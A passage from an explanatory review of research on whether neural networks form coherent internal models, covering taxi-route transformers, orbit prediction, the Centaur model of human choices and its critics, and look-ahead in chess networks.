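MIT's news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* overstates the results when it reports that detours made all the navigation models fail. The random-walk model coped with random detours at half its turns. It did worse when the researchers forced the legal turn it had rated least likely, but even with such detours at three quarters of its turns, 51% of its routes were valid. In the article, Vafa suggests that random data help because they cover more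 of the possible moves, including bad ones that an expert would never make. Training data made up of shortest routes contain few examples of what happens after a wrong turn.

People's mental maps are distorted too. Many people remember a curved road as straight, or two streets as meeting at a right angle when they don't. Manhattan drivers might also draw a strange map, and Vafa and colleagues didn't test any drivers. But a driver who misremembers the angle of a street usually still knows where it leads and can reach their destination after a wrong turn. The model's trouble with detours is therefore better evidence that it differs from people than its odd-looking map is.

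### A map that the routes did not reveal

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found a good map of Manhattan. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use the model's activations to tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there.

They also showed that the model uses this information. They placed the taxi one move from its destination, then changed the activations to indicate a different corner, also one move away but in another direction. If the model navigates by its internal position, it should make the correct move for the new corner. It did so in 93% of 200 trials, compared with none when they left the activations alone and 8% when they inserted a random intersection. The model also has an internal signal for the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the model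 still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to how the model stores its map. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its activations. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may then output a turn that exists only at that other intersection. These errors happen mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from its end made up 0.1% of training positions, but 5.4% of positions in the test used to draw the map.

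Many of these slips are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. A model that confuses B with C in the small town will still choose a legal next turn.

This changes what the same-corner test shows. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations indicated the right intersection after both routes. The model therefore represented its position correctly at that point, and the errors came later, on a difficult continuation. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the true position, the test score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Some errors remained, so weak position signals may not explain all of them.

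Inferring a bad map from bad routes is therefore as risky as inferring a good map from good ones. The original conclusion still largely holds for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1% in the model trained with altered street lengths. Changing the internal position also rarely worked. Vafa and colleagues had trained a probe that read the shortest-route model's position correctly in 91% of cases, so the model contains some of this information but seems to make little use of it. Both models do have a working compass, and the model whose directions most resembled an expert driver's seems to have relied on it more than on a map.

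A model's map depends on the training method as well as the training routes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer on the Manhattan routes to predict its own next internal state in addition to the next turn, and the map reconstructed from its routes was closer to the real one. Beckmann and colleagues compared two random-walk models of the same size and could read 95% of street connections from the activations of the model trained this way, compared with 82% for the other. The success rate on detours barely changed, at 78.5% compared with 77.5%.

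### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with his law of gravitation, which also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

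They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, in which each planet moved under the sun's gravity alone. It predicted orbits in new systems very well. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

To find out what else the model had learned, they developed the inductive-bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples in one way instead of another. In the small town, the probe would work like this:

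1. Give each corner a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Fine-tune the model on a few labelled routes, which means training it further on this small set.
3. Ask it to label other routes.
4. Start again with the original model and new random labels, and repeat many times.

If the model sorts routes by the corner where they end, "East" and "South, East, North" should always get the same label, while routes to different corners should often get different ones. The two scores are

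R = share of matching labels among pairs of inputs in the same state
D = share of differing labels among pairs in different states

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores, R and D, so that 0 means no information and 1 is perfect. They applied the probe to a transformer trained on moves along a line with five positions. Its top predicted moves were always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for R and 0.68 for D.

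On the board game Othello, where other researchers have found networks that track the board, the transformer was more likely to give two different boards the same label if they allowed the same next moves. Likewise, the taxi model had similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns. Despite the low scores, training on game records helped the transformer learn to identify which player had more pieces. After fine-tuning on that task, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer that had the same fine-tuning but no earlier training.

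For planets, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The orbit model did poorly on the probe, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law gives it as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the simplest formula that fitted the model's predictions, using five different samples of test data.

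| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, but three of these formulas don't contain the distance. The cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the force in formulas 2 and 5 can't even double, whatever the masses.

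Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it made up a different law for each sample. All five formulas describe the predictions of one fine-tuned model, so a more cautious reading is that those predictions follow no simple law and the search fitted each formula to quirks of its sample.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its path round a much heavier sun, so the model could not infer the size of the force from positions alone. The researchers allowed for this by including two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and for that model the search returned m₁/e^r. This formula at least gets smaller with distance, but it is still not Newton's. When they gave the true states to a simple method that copies from the most similar examples, the search found Newton's law in all five samples,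 so the test can succeed.

In a small extra test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's positions and ten unlabeled values of the force. Most of their force predictions for the remaining positions were poor, even though Newton's law appears in many of the texts they learned from.

### Kepler's method or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of the failure on how Vafa and colleagues encoded the positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word. The model had to learn which intervals were next to each other, such as 3,500 and 3,501, and it did so only roughly. In its representation of these words, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate a planet's distance from the sun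 or the gravitational force, which depends on that distance.

Liu and colleagues instead gave the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added a little noise during training to keep small errors from building up. It still didn't learn Newton's approach. When it could use the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations more accurately (R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) than the force (about 0.9). The transformer seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have done.

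When they let the transformer use only the last two positions, the result reversed, with an R² of 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Newton's laws need no more than two positions, because over a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous − (GM / r³) × current × Δt²

where M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. For example, take GM = 1 and Δt = 0.1, and let a planet move from (0.995, −0.0998) to (1, 0). If it kept going straight, it would reach (1.005, 0.0998). The last term subtracts 0.01 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.995, 0.0998), a point on the circular orbit.

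The ellipse method predicted better than the force method because using many positions averages out noise. Training that rewards only accurate prediction therefore does not favour the force method. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force method would generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. Their suspicion is plausible because, for instance, a spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its old ellipse, so fitting one ellipse to all its past positions would give the wrong path.

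Liu and colleagues also used an easier setting than Vafa and colleagues did. Every sun had the same mass, whereas in the earlier data the mass varied tenfold, and a model that sees only two positions can't work out the mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, so they didn't establish that the model uses the force. Still, the study shows that an orbit model need not be a jumble of rules and may have a coherent method that people also used, even if it isn't the one a physicist would hope for.

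### One picture, two ways of drawing it

The two networks described earlier that draw the same skull raise a similar problem, because the picture doesn't show how either network is organised. Kumar and colleagues used them to argue for the *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, for example by working out each half of a symmetric face separately. It is entangled if things that should vary independently affect each other. Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training towards a fixed goal tends to produce both faults.

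Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred one of the skull networks without aiming for a skull. Their networks started small and grew, and left-right symmetry appeared well before anything that looked like a skull. Some units in these networks compute a bell curve, which has the same value at 3 as at −3. Anything built only on such a unit is also symmetric, so later features could inherit the symmetry.

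This helps explain why changing one weight could alter the bred skull's mouth without disturbing the rest of the face, while changing one in the trained copy only smeared the picture. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples they printed, but published the full set. They also looked at combinations of units and changed many weights at once to check whether they had missed a hidden order, and the contrast remained.

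Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, show why this could matter once training continues. The function |x|, which drops the minus sign from a number, can be built from two units:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose a network multiplies this sum by a single weight k. If further training on positive numbers alone changes k from 1 to 0.5, the outputs for negative numbers also halve, so the function stays symmetric. A fractured network might instead compute a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x). With a = b = 1, it gives the same outputs as the first network with k = 1, but training on positive numbers changes only a, so the function is no longer symmetric.

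Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained networks on part of a picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth, to open the mouth and then close it. After 30 rounds, the bred network still drew the rest of the face well, while the network from ordinary training had gradually corrupted it. The advantage disappeared when they painted an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, which doesn't fit the way the bred network is organised. Adding spare units to the bred network made it forget more. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to get similar order from ordinary training by adding a penalty that favours regular patterns inside the network.

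### From small networks to large ones

The skull and |x| experiments used very small networks that each learned a single picture or function. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on a great many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetric, and that the design of larger models might also help.

They cite other researchers' evidence from inside larger networks. One source, the 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, describes a network trained on Othello games that tracked the board with many narrow rules for particular squares instead of a few general ones. They also point to the rules of thumb that language models, including Claude, use for arithmetic. But as the section on arithmetic explained, such rules can also be parts of one orderly mechanism.

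Kumar and colleagues compared only outputs in their own tests of large models. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but every time it counted 10 animals instead of 9 in a group of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as evidence that it used separate procedures for adding different things, but it might equally have used one procedure that worked less reliably with some words than others. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean that it had one general procedure or that it covered more special cases.

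The taxi study also tested larger models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed where all three people sat. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Nobody gave the puzzles to people, who might also fail to notice that two sets of clues are equivalent.

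Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, uses the same intermediate result to add 6 and 8 as to find the month six months after August. Moving that result from one kind of question to the other worked, which it should not have if addition in the model were thoroughly fractured. But Llama often failed at the next step, so sharing a mechanism for one step did not make the whole answer reliable.

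## Centaur, a language model trained to choose as people do

Marcel Binz, a cognitive scientist at the German research centre Helmholtz Munich, and an international team created Centaur by fine-tuning a language model on records of psychological experiments to predict what the volunteers chose. They deliberately trained it to choose as people do, whereas any resemblance to people in the systems described so far was a by-product of learning to win games, label pictures, continue texts or predict orbits.

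Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained Centaur on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. People played slot machines, memorised letters, guessed the weather from tarot cards or picked the odd one out of three objects. The researchers rewrote each experiment by hand as plain text. Each text starts with the instructions, then records every key one person pressed over a whole session and what happened after each press.

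The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They left those weights unchanged and trained small additions to them. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a grid of weights W, the same layer in Centaur computes

XW + αXL₁L₂

The number α sets how much the addition counts. L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows, so for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two together would hold 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. The training penalty applied only to the words that recorded a person's choice, so Centaur learned to predict choices and not the instructions or results around them.

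### How well Centaur predicts

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Before each choice, the model received the whole session so far and gave every option a probability. Its score over T choices is

−(1/T) Σ ln p_t

where p_t is the probability it gave to the option the person actually chose. A perfect predictor scores 0, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. The team compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 specialised models, mostly from cognitive science, each suited to particular kinds of task.

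| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On new participants, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one experiment.

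The second test used the two-step task. In the usual version, a player picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens there, who may hand over treasure. Suppose a ship takes the rare route and the player finds treasure. A player using a "model-free" strategy repeats the choice that led to treasure and takes the same ship again. A player using a "model-based" strategy considers where the ships usually go and takes the other ship, because it is more likely to reach that planet. Most people mix the two strategies. Binz and colleagues replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, a story absent from Psych-101, and Centaur still predicted people's choices better than rival models did.

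The game with three slot machines was fairly close to Centaur's training data, since Psych-101 includes games with two machines and games with more than three. The specialised model did badly partly because the team had fitted it to a two-machine game. Logical reasoning was further from the training data, which contained no experiments of that kind. Centaur also scored better than Llama in six other kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games, though one of the six differences was not statistically significant.

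### What the team claims

The 2024 preprint was titled *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition*. According to Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, the preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and the version in *Nature* toned this down. According to the *Nature* abstract, Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". This is a very broad claim about behaviour, but the paper leaves turning the model into a unified theory of cognition as the next step. Publicity went further, as in Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

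Binz was more modest when he spoke to The New York Times (2025). "We essentially taught it to mimic the choices," he said, and he agreed that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He hoped it could serve as a benchmark for new theories. Olivia Guest, who objects to inferring mechanisms from matching data, told the newspaper that prediction here was "a red herring", because Centaur was built without a theory of cognition.

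Orr and colleagues give a reason why a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. A theory of cognition rules out some behaviour. For instance, no serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but the method that produced Centaur could fit data showing that pattern. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition".

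This objection applies more to the training method than to the finished model, which did pick up some human limits. In one experiment, volunteers had to predict the moves of either human players or an artificial player. They found the artificial player harder to predict, and Centaur was also less accurate on it, predicting 35% of its moves correctly compared with 64% for human players. Binz takes this as a sign that Centaur has picked up something important about human cognition. We would also expect this result from any good imitation of the volunteers, however the imitation works.

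### Predicting a gambler without learning the game

Suppose a woman plays two slot machines for 101 rounds. The left one pays out 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and the odds swap halfway through. She keeps track of her wins and losses, and a few rounds after the swap she moves to the right machine. In the 100 rounds after the first, she chooses the same machine as in the previous round 90 times.

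Now take a rule that gives a 90% probability to whatever she chose last. From the second round on, it scores

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

which is less than half the score for guessing. The rule contains nothing about payouts. It works because her last choice already reflects what she has learned. When she gives up on the left machine, the rule is wrong once, and then it predicts "right" because she has just gone there. Clever Hans got his arithmetic from his questioners in much the same way.

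The rule fails when it plays by itself, because it can only copy its own last choice, except in the 10% of rounds when it switches machines, whether it is winning or losing. If it starts on a random machine, on average it spends half its rounds on each and wins 50% of the time, no better than choosing at random. If the woman is on the better machine in 85% of rounds, she wins 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2, or 71% of the time.

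Real choices contain many patterns that a predictor can use like this. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* reports that when people predict random events with fixed odds, their guesses keep drifting towards recent outcomes. People also differ in how readily they switch, and a model that reads the session so far can adjust to the person. The specialised models were less able to adjust, because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers normally fit such models to each person separately, so the comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage.

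Checks by Binz and colleagues suggest how much these patterns matter. For two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between payments at different times, they estimated the best fit a model could be expected to reach given the randomness in people's answers. Centaur did substantially better than this limit, which they explain by its ability to use patterns across a session that the standard estimate leaves out. When they gave Centaur each question without the person's other answers, it only matched the specialised models and reached about half of the limit. Its whole lead over those models in these two experiments therefore came from the surrounding choices.

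### Taking away the task

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) removed the task information and the choice history separately. Centaur still beat the specialised models when it had the choice history but no task information. In other tasks, where they removed the history, it did worse than those models. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from how one choice follows another, and that it may have learned a shortcut that is insensitive to the task.

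Researchers at Zhejiang University went further in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They took the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best and altered the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of the session.
- They deleted everything except the keys the person had pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text said.

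With the instructions deleted or replaced, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the key presses left, it beat them on two. The researchers infer that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions.

The result with key presses alone is the most striking, because a list of letters doesn't show what the person was trying to do. The instruction to answer J is a weaker test than it looks, because the volunteers never received it and the record showed them pressing other keys. Anyone asked to predict their next key would soon have disregarded it too. This test shows that Centaur can predict well without correct instructions, but it doesn't show that Centaur is unable to follow any. Centaur also predicted best with the original text, so it uses some of the information that the researchers removed.

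Xie and Zhu's word "shortcut" needs a similar qualification. People do have streaks and habits, and a model that captures them has learned something true about people. Relying on these patterns becomes a shortcut when researchers take the model's score as evidence of how people respond to the task itself.

### Letting Centaur play by itself

Namazova and colleagues tested how Centaur behaves without a record of a person's earlier choices. After each round, they added Centaur's own choice and its result to the text and let it continue.

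Their first game had two slot machines whose odds of 80% and 20% swapped after round 50. To test prediction, they used choices generated by a simple learning formula instead of human data. After a machine yields a reward r (1 or 0), the formula updates its estimate V of that machine's value:

V ← V + 0.5(r − V)

If the estimate starts at 0.5, a win raises it to 0.75 and a loss after that lowers it to 0.375. The machine with the higher estimate is the more likely next choice. Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap. In some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end, as a rule of pure repetition might, and in others it switched between the two as if at random. Although Llama predicted the choices less well, its own switching was more like the formula's.

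The second game, the horizon task, was part of Centaur's training. People first make four assigned choices, then either one or six free choices. When they have six, they more often start with the less promising machine, because what they learn may help them later. When Centaur played the game itself, it did not show this effect, and its choices did not improve over the six rounds as people's do. The third test, in which players must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes, was not in its training data. Centaur made far more errors than people on this test, both by keeping to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

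Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself. They reported that in the horizon task it earned about as much as people (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. In the two-step task, its runs ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based, as people's do. The two sets of findings on the horizon task can both be right, because a player who explores equally in short and long games could match people's average while missing the effect that the experiment was designed to reveal. The two-step result is better evidence of human-like play, because Centaur reproduced the spread between individuals as well as an average.

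Other tests found more obvious differences. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that Centaur lacks basic human constraints and so behaves implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways. Memory is the clearest case, since a transformer can draw on any earlier word in its input, while people can keep only three or four items in mind.

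### The ascription fallacy

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for a mistake they see in interpretations of Centaur. The mistake is to observe that an AI system performs like people, conclude that it computes like people, and then explain its outputs with theories about people. A psychologist might say that a volunteer in the two-step task switched ships because she combined her knowledge of the routes with the value of each planet. Centaur may switch at the same moment, but that doesn't justify the same explanation. The match is also weaker evidence than usual of human-like computation, because Centaur was trained to produce it.

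Centaur's match to people's response times may follow from its match to their choices. People usually take longer over a choice when they are less certain. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in people's response times, compared with 77% for the specialised models. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities Centaur gives to the choices. A model that predicts choices well should therefore also predict response times well, even though its own computing time is unrelated to how hard a person finds the question.

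Da Pelo and colleagues' own tests are less convincing than this argument. They listed four things that a system should have if it performs the two-step task as people do: values that change immediately after feedback, an explicit calculation that combines routes with rewards, memory for recent events, and a human limit on that memory. They credited Centaur only with the memory. In their view, it failed the first requirement because its weights don't change during a game, and the second because its design includes no explicit calculation of that kind. But a network with fixed weights can compute running values from the history in its input. It can also learn calculations that nobody designed. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller relative of Centaur's base model, learned to add by representing numbers on circles. Finding out whether Centaur has learned to combine routes with rewards would require examining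 its activations, which Da Pelo and colleagues did not do.

Next, Da Pelo and colleagues gave the two-step task to five general-purpose models without fine-tuning them on Psych-101. The models could consult a file, unavailable to the volunteers, that listed which choices would pay out in the current round. With the file, the models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51. When the researchers removed it, the scores of the two models they retested worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, almost the same as guessing, so the earlier scores may not show that Centaur's fit is ordinary. The researchers also had to estimate the probabilities by asking each question 150 times, and they acknowledge that the comparison with Centaur is not like for like.

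### Centaur and brain activity

Binz and colleagues also reported that fine-tuning on choices brought Centaur's activations closer to human brain activity. They used scans of 94 people playing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a formula on two parts of the scan to predict the region's activity from the model's activations, then tested it on a third part. Centaur's activations gave better predictions than Llama's at every layer they compared, with a correlation that peaked at about 0.37. In a second set of scans, of five people reading sentences, Centaur's correlation was higher by an average of only 0.007, and the difference was not significant at any single layer.

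The most accurate predictions were for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one players used to press buttons. Binz and colleagues suggest that Centaur may do well there because it predicts the players' choices well. If so, the motor cortex result adds little to the evidence from behaviour. Centaur also did better than Llama in regions associated with reward, where button presses are a less obvious explanation. Even there, the fitted formula has the same limits as a probe, so it can't show that Centaur and the brain process information in the same way.

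Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show how easily such matches arise. They asked three general-purpose models to give an activity level for each of 14 brain regions at every decision, and these levels correlated with real scans at 0.86 to 0.93. But the instructions included an example of a real pattern. Some regions are consistently more active than others in this task, so a model could score highly by repeating the example. Centaur's correlations measure whether the activity within a region rises and falls at the right moments, which is harder to match. The experiment is a useful warning about correlations across regions, but it barely weakens Binz and colleagues' result.

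### What Centaur is good for

Critics of Centaur generally praise Psych-101, which puts data from many separate experiments into one format that other researchers can use. The model is useful where accurate prediction is enough. Binz and colleagues suggest using it to try out experiments before recruiting anyone, for example to estimate how many participants a study needs. Namazova and colleagues agree that a simulator of participants needn't explain anything, just as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is useful without modelling how they fold. But they found Centaur unreliable when it has no record of a real person's earlier responses to work from, as is the case when it simulates a participant.

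Researchers can also use Centaur's predictions to find where a theory falls short. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had each rated good (1) or bad (0). The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Given the data, DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and follow the most accurate expert only to break a tie. This rule fit the choices better than the theories in the original study did, scoring 181.7 on a measure where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, so the choices were more predictable than the rule implied.

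Binz and colleagues then looked at the ten choices where Centaur had the largest advantage over the rule. The examples they print all show people choosing the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The team therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend. Each product's score became

σ × (ratings weighted 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

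If one product has the ratings 1, 0, 0, 1 and another has 0, 1, 1, 1, the weighted ratings favour the first by 1.125 to 0.875, while the simple count favours the second by 3 to 2. The blend favours the first if σ is above 0.8. With σ fitted to each person, the blend scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur. Unlike Centaur, it can be read as a claim about how people weigh advice.

For this procedure, Centaur only has to identify predictable choices that the current theory misses. It does not have to use the same internal process as people. Researchers still have to find out why those choices are predictable. Centaur may have predicted them from a person's habits earlier in the session, in which case a better theory of the task would still miss them.

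## Networks whose internals did resemble human ones

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to make the choices people make, but nobody yet knows whether it reaches them by the same process. Researchers have also found recognisably human concepts in networks that were not trained to imitate people. AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, learned only by playing against itself, but McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that its network represents concepts that human players use.

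Litman (2026) explains in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* that researchers trained simple probes to read chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. They repeated this at different layers, and on versions of the network saved at different points in training, to map where and when each concept appeared. The "bishop pair", which means still having both bishops, was clearest in the middle to late layers and very late in training. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it can't have copied the concept from people. But showing that it uses the bishop pair to choose its moves would require a test that alters the activations.

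### Tracking a board from a list of moves

Kenneth Li and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 on a transformer that predicts moves in Othello. In this game, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over, so a single move can change many squares. The transformer learned from lists of legal moves, without seeing a board or the rules, yet probes could read the contents of each square from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on that board, which showed that it was using its internal board to make predictions.

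In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With this format, the same rules apply on every turn. According to Litman, Adam Karvonen found in 2024 that a language model trained only on the written moves of chess games also represents the board and uses that representation.

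A person who follows a game by listening to the moves also has to keep track of the board, so the content of this representation is human-like. But the network may not update it as a person would, since the later Othello study found many narrow rules where a person would apply a single rule.

### Future moves inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess engine that, like KataGo, combines a neural network with search. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network itself looks ahead before any search begins. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item and gives every legal move a probability.

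They used puzzles with a single winning line that Leela's network solves and a weaker network doesn't, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve them. The first move in the line is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's follow-up. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) summarises the three tests.

For the first test, Jenner and colleagues slightly changed each board, such as by removing a piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They used activation patching, copying the activations for one square at a time from the network's run on the changed board into its run on the original. Copying the activations for the square where the *third* move would land had an unusually large effect on the probability the network gave the correct first move.

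Certain attention heads pass information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In the second test, cutting that single link also made the correct move much less likely. In the third test, a probe predicted the third move from the activations. The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, measured how much one of these heads matters. Disrupting it had the largest effect in puzzles where the opponent immediately captures the piece that has just moved. In those puzzles, the disruption lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 0.73, which roughly halves the odds. For example, a probability of 80% would fall to about 66%. The rest of the network can evidently still favour the move without this head.

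Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, though the probe for the seventh did only somewhat better than one applied to a random network. In 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play, disrupting the squares used by one line often made the network switch to the other. Human players also compare alternatives before they move.

The network's look-ahead also has features that a player wouldn't expect. Which heads matter depends on whether successive moves land on the same square and whether checkmate is near. The opponent's replies had no significant direct effect when they landed on a square that no other move in the line landed on, although a person calculating a line has to imagine each reply. Probes found some information about those replies, so Cruz suspects that the network uses it indirectly, in a way patching doesn't capture.

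Such parallels are easy to overstate. Litman studied Maia-3, a chess network trained to imitate human players, which takes a player's rating as an input. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted the computation for several kinds of move towards later layers. Litman notes that human experts also plan more deeply than beginners. But using later layers doesn't mean the network is planning further ahead, and in Litman's tests the shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves.

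### A winning move found and then rejected

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues passed the activations at each layer of Leela's network through its final step to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, it would have played the winning move at a middle layer but chose a different move by the last. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and that met the same basic conditions.

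The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on the forgotten puzzles, and the look-ahead worked much as it did in the solved ones. The forgotten puzzles differed in the kind of move they required. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. The late layers increasingly favoured safe features of a position, such as a protected king, over threats. When the researchers pushed the activations against that preference, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

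This shows that caution kept the network from choosing some solutions, but it isn't separate evidence of look-ahead. Most of the solutions were sacrifices, so a push towards aggressive play would recover some of them regardless of how the middle layers had found them. The evidence connecting those layers to look-ahead comes from the repeated tests.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. The network's rejection of a sacrifice is therefore poorly explained by the reasons an observer would assume for a human player, who might have missed the idea or doubted that it worked. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those need only two moves. A person who had seen a mate in two would play it. Leela's network thus has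 a mechanism that resembles human calculation, but other parts of the network can override it where a person would trust the calculation.

### A disease the model does not name

When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, the steps looked unfamiliar, but when they used the same method on its answer to a medical question, the steps looked more human. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain below her right ribs, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. Asked which one other symptom to check for, Claude suggested disturbed vision.

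In the trace, the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that neither the prompt nor the answer named. Those features then activated features for other symptoms of pre-eclampsia, including disturbed vision. Features for gall-bladder and bile-duct disease were also active, but more weakly. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude suggested a symptom that fitted bile-duct disease instead.

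A doctor would also go from symptoms to a likely disease and then to a question that could confirm it. The suppression shows that the unnamed disease mattered to Claude's answer, but not that Claude weighs the competing diseases as a doctor would. A few successful prompts also can't establish how often Claude follows these steps.

### Silent words in a shared workspace

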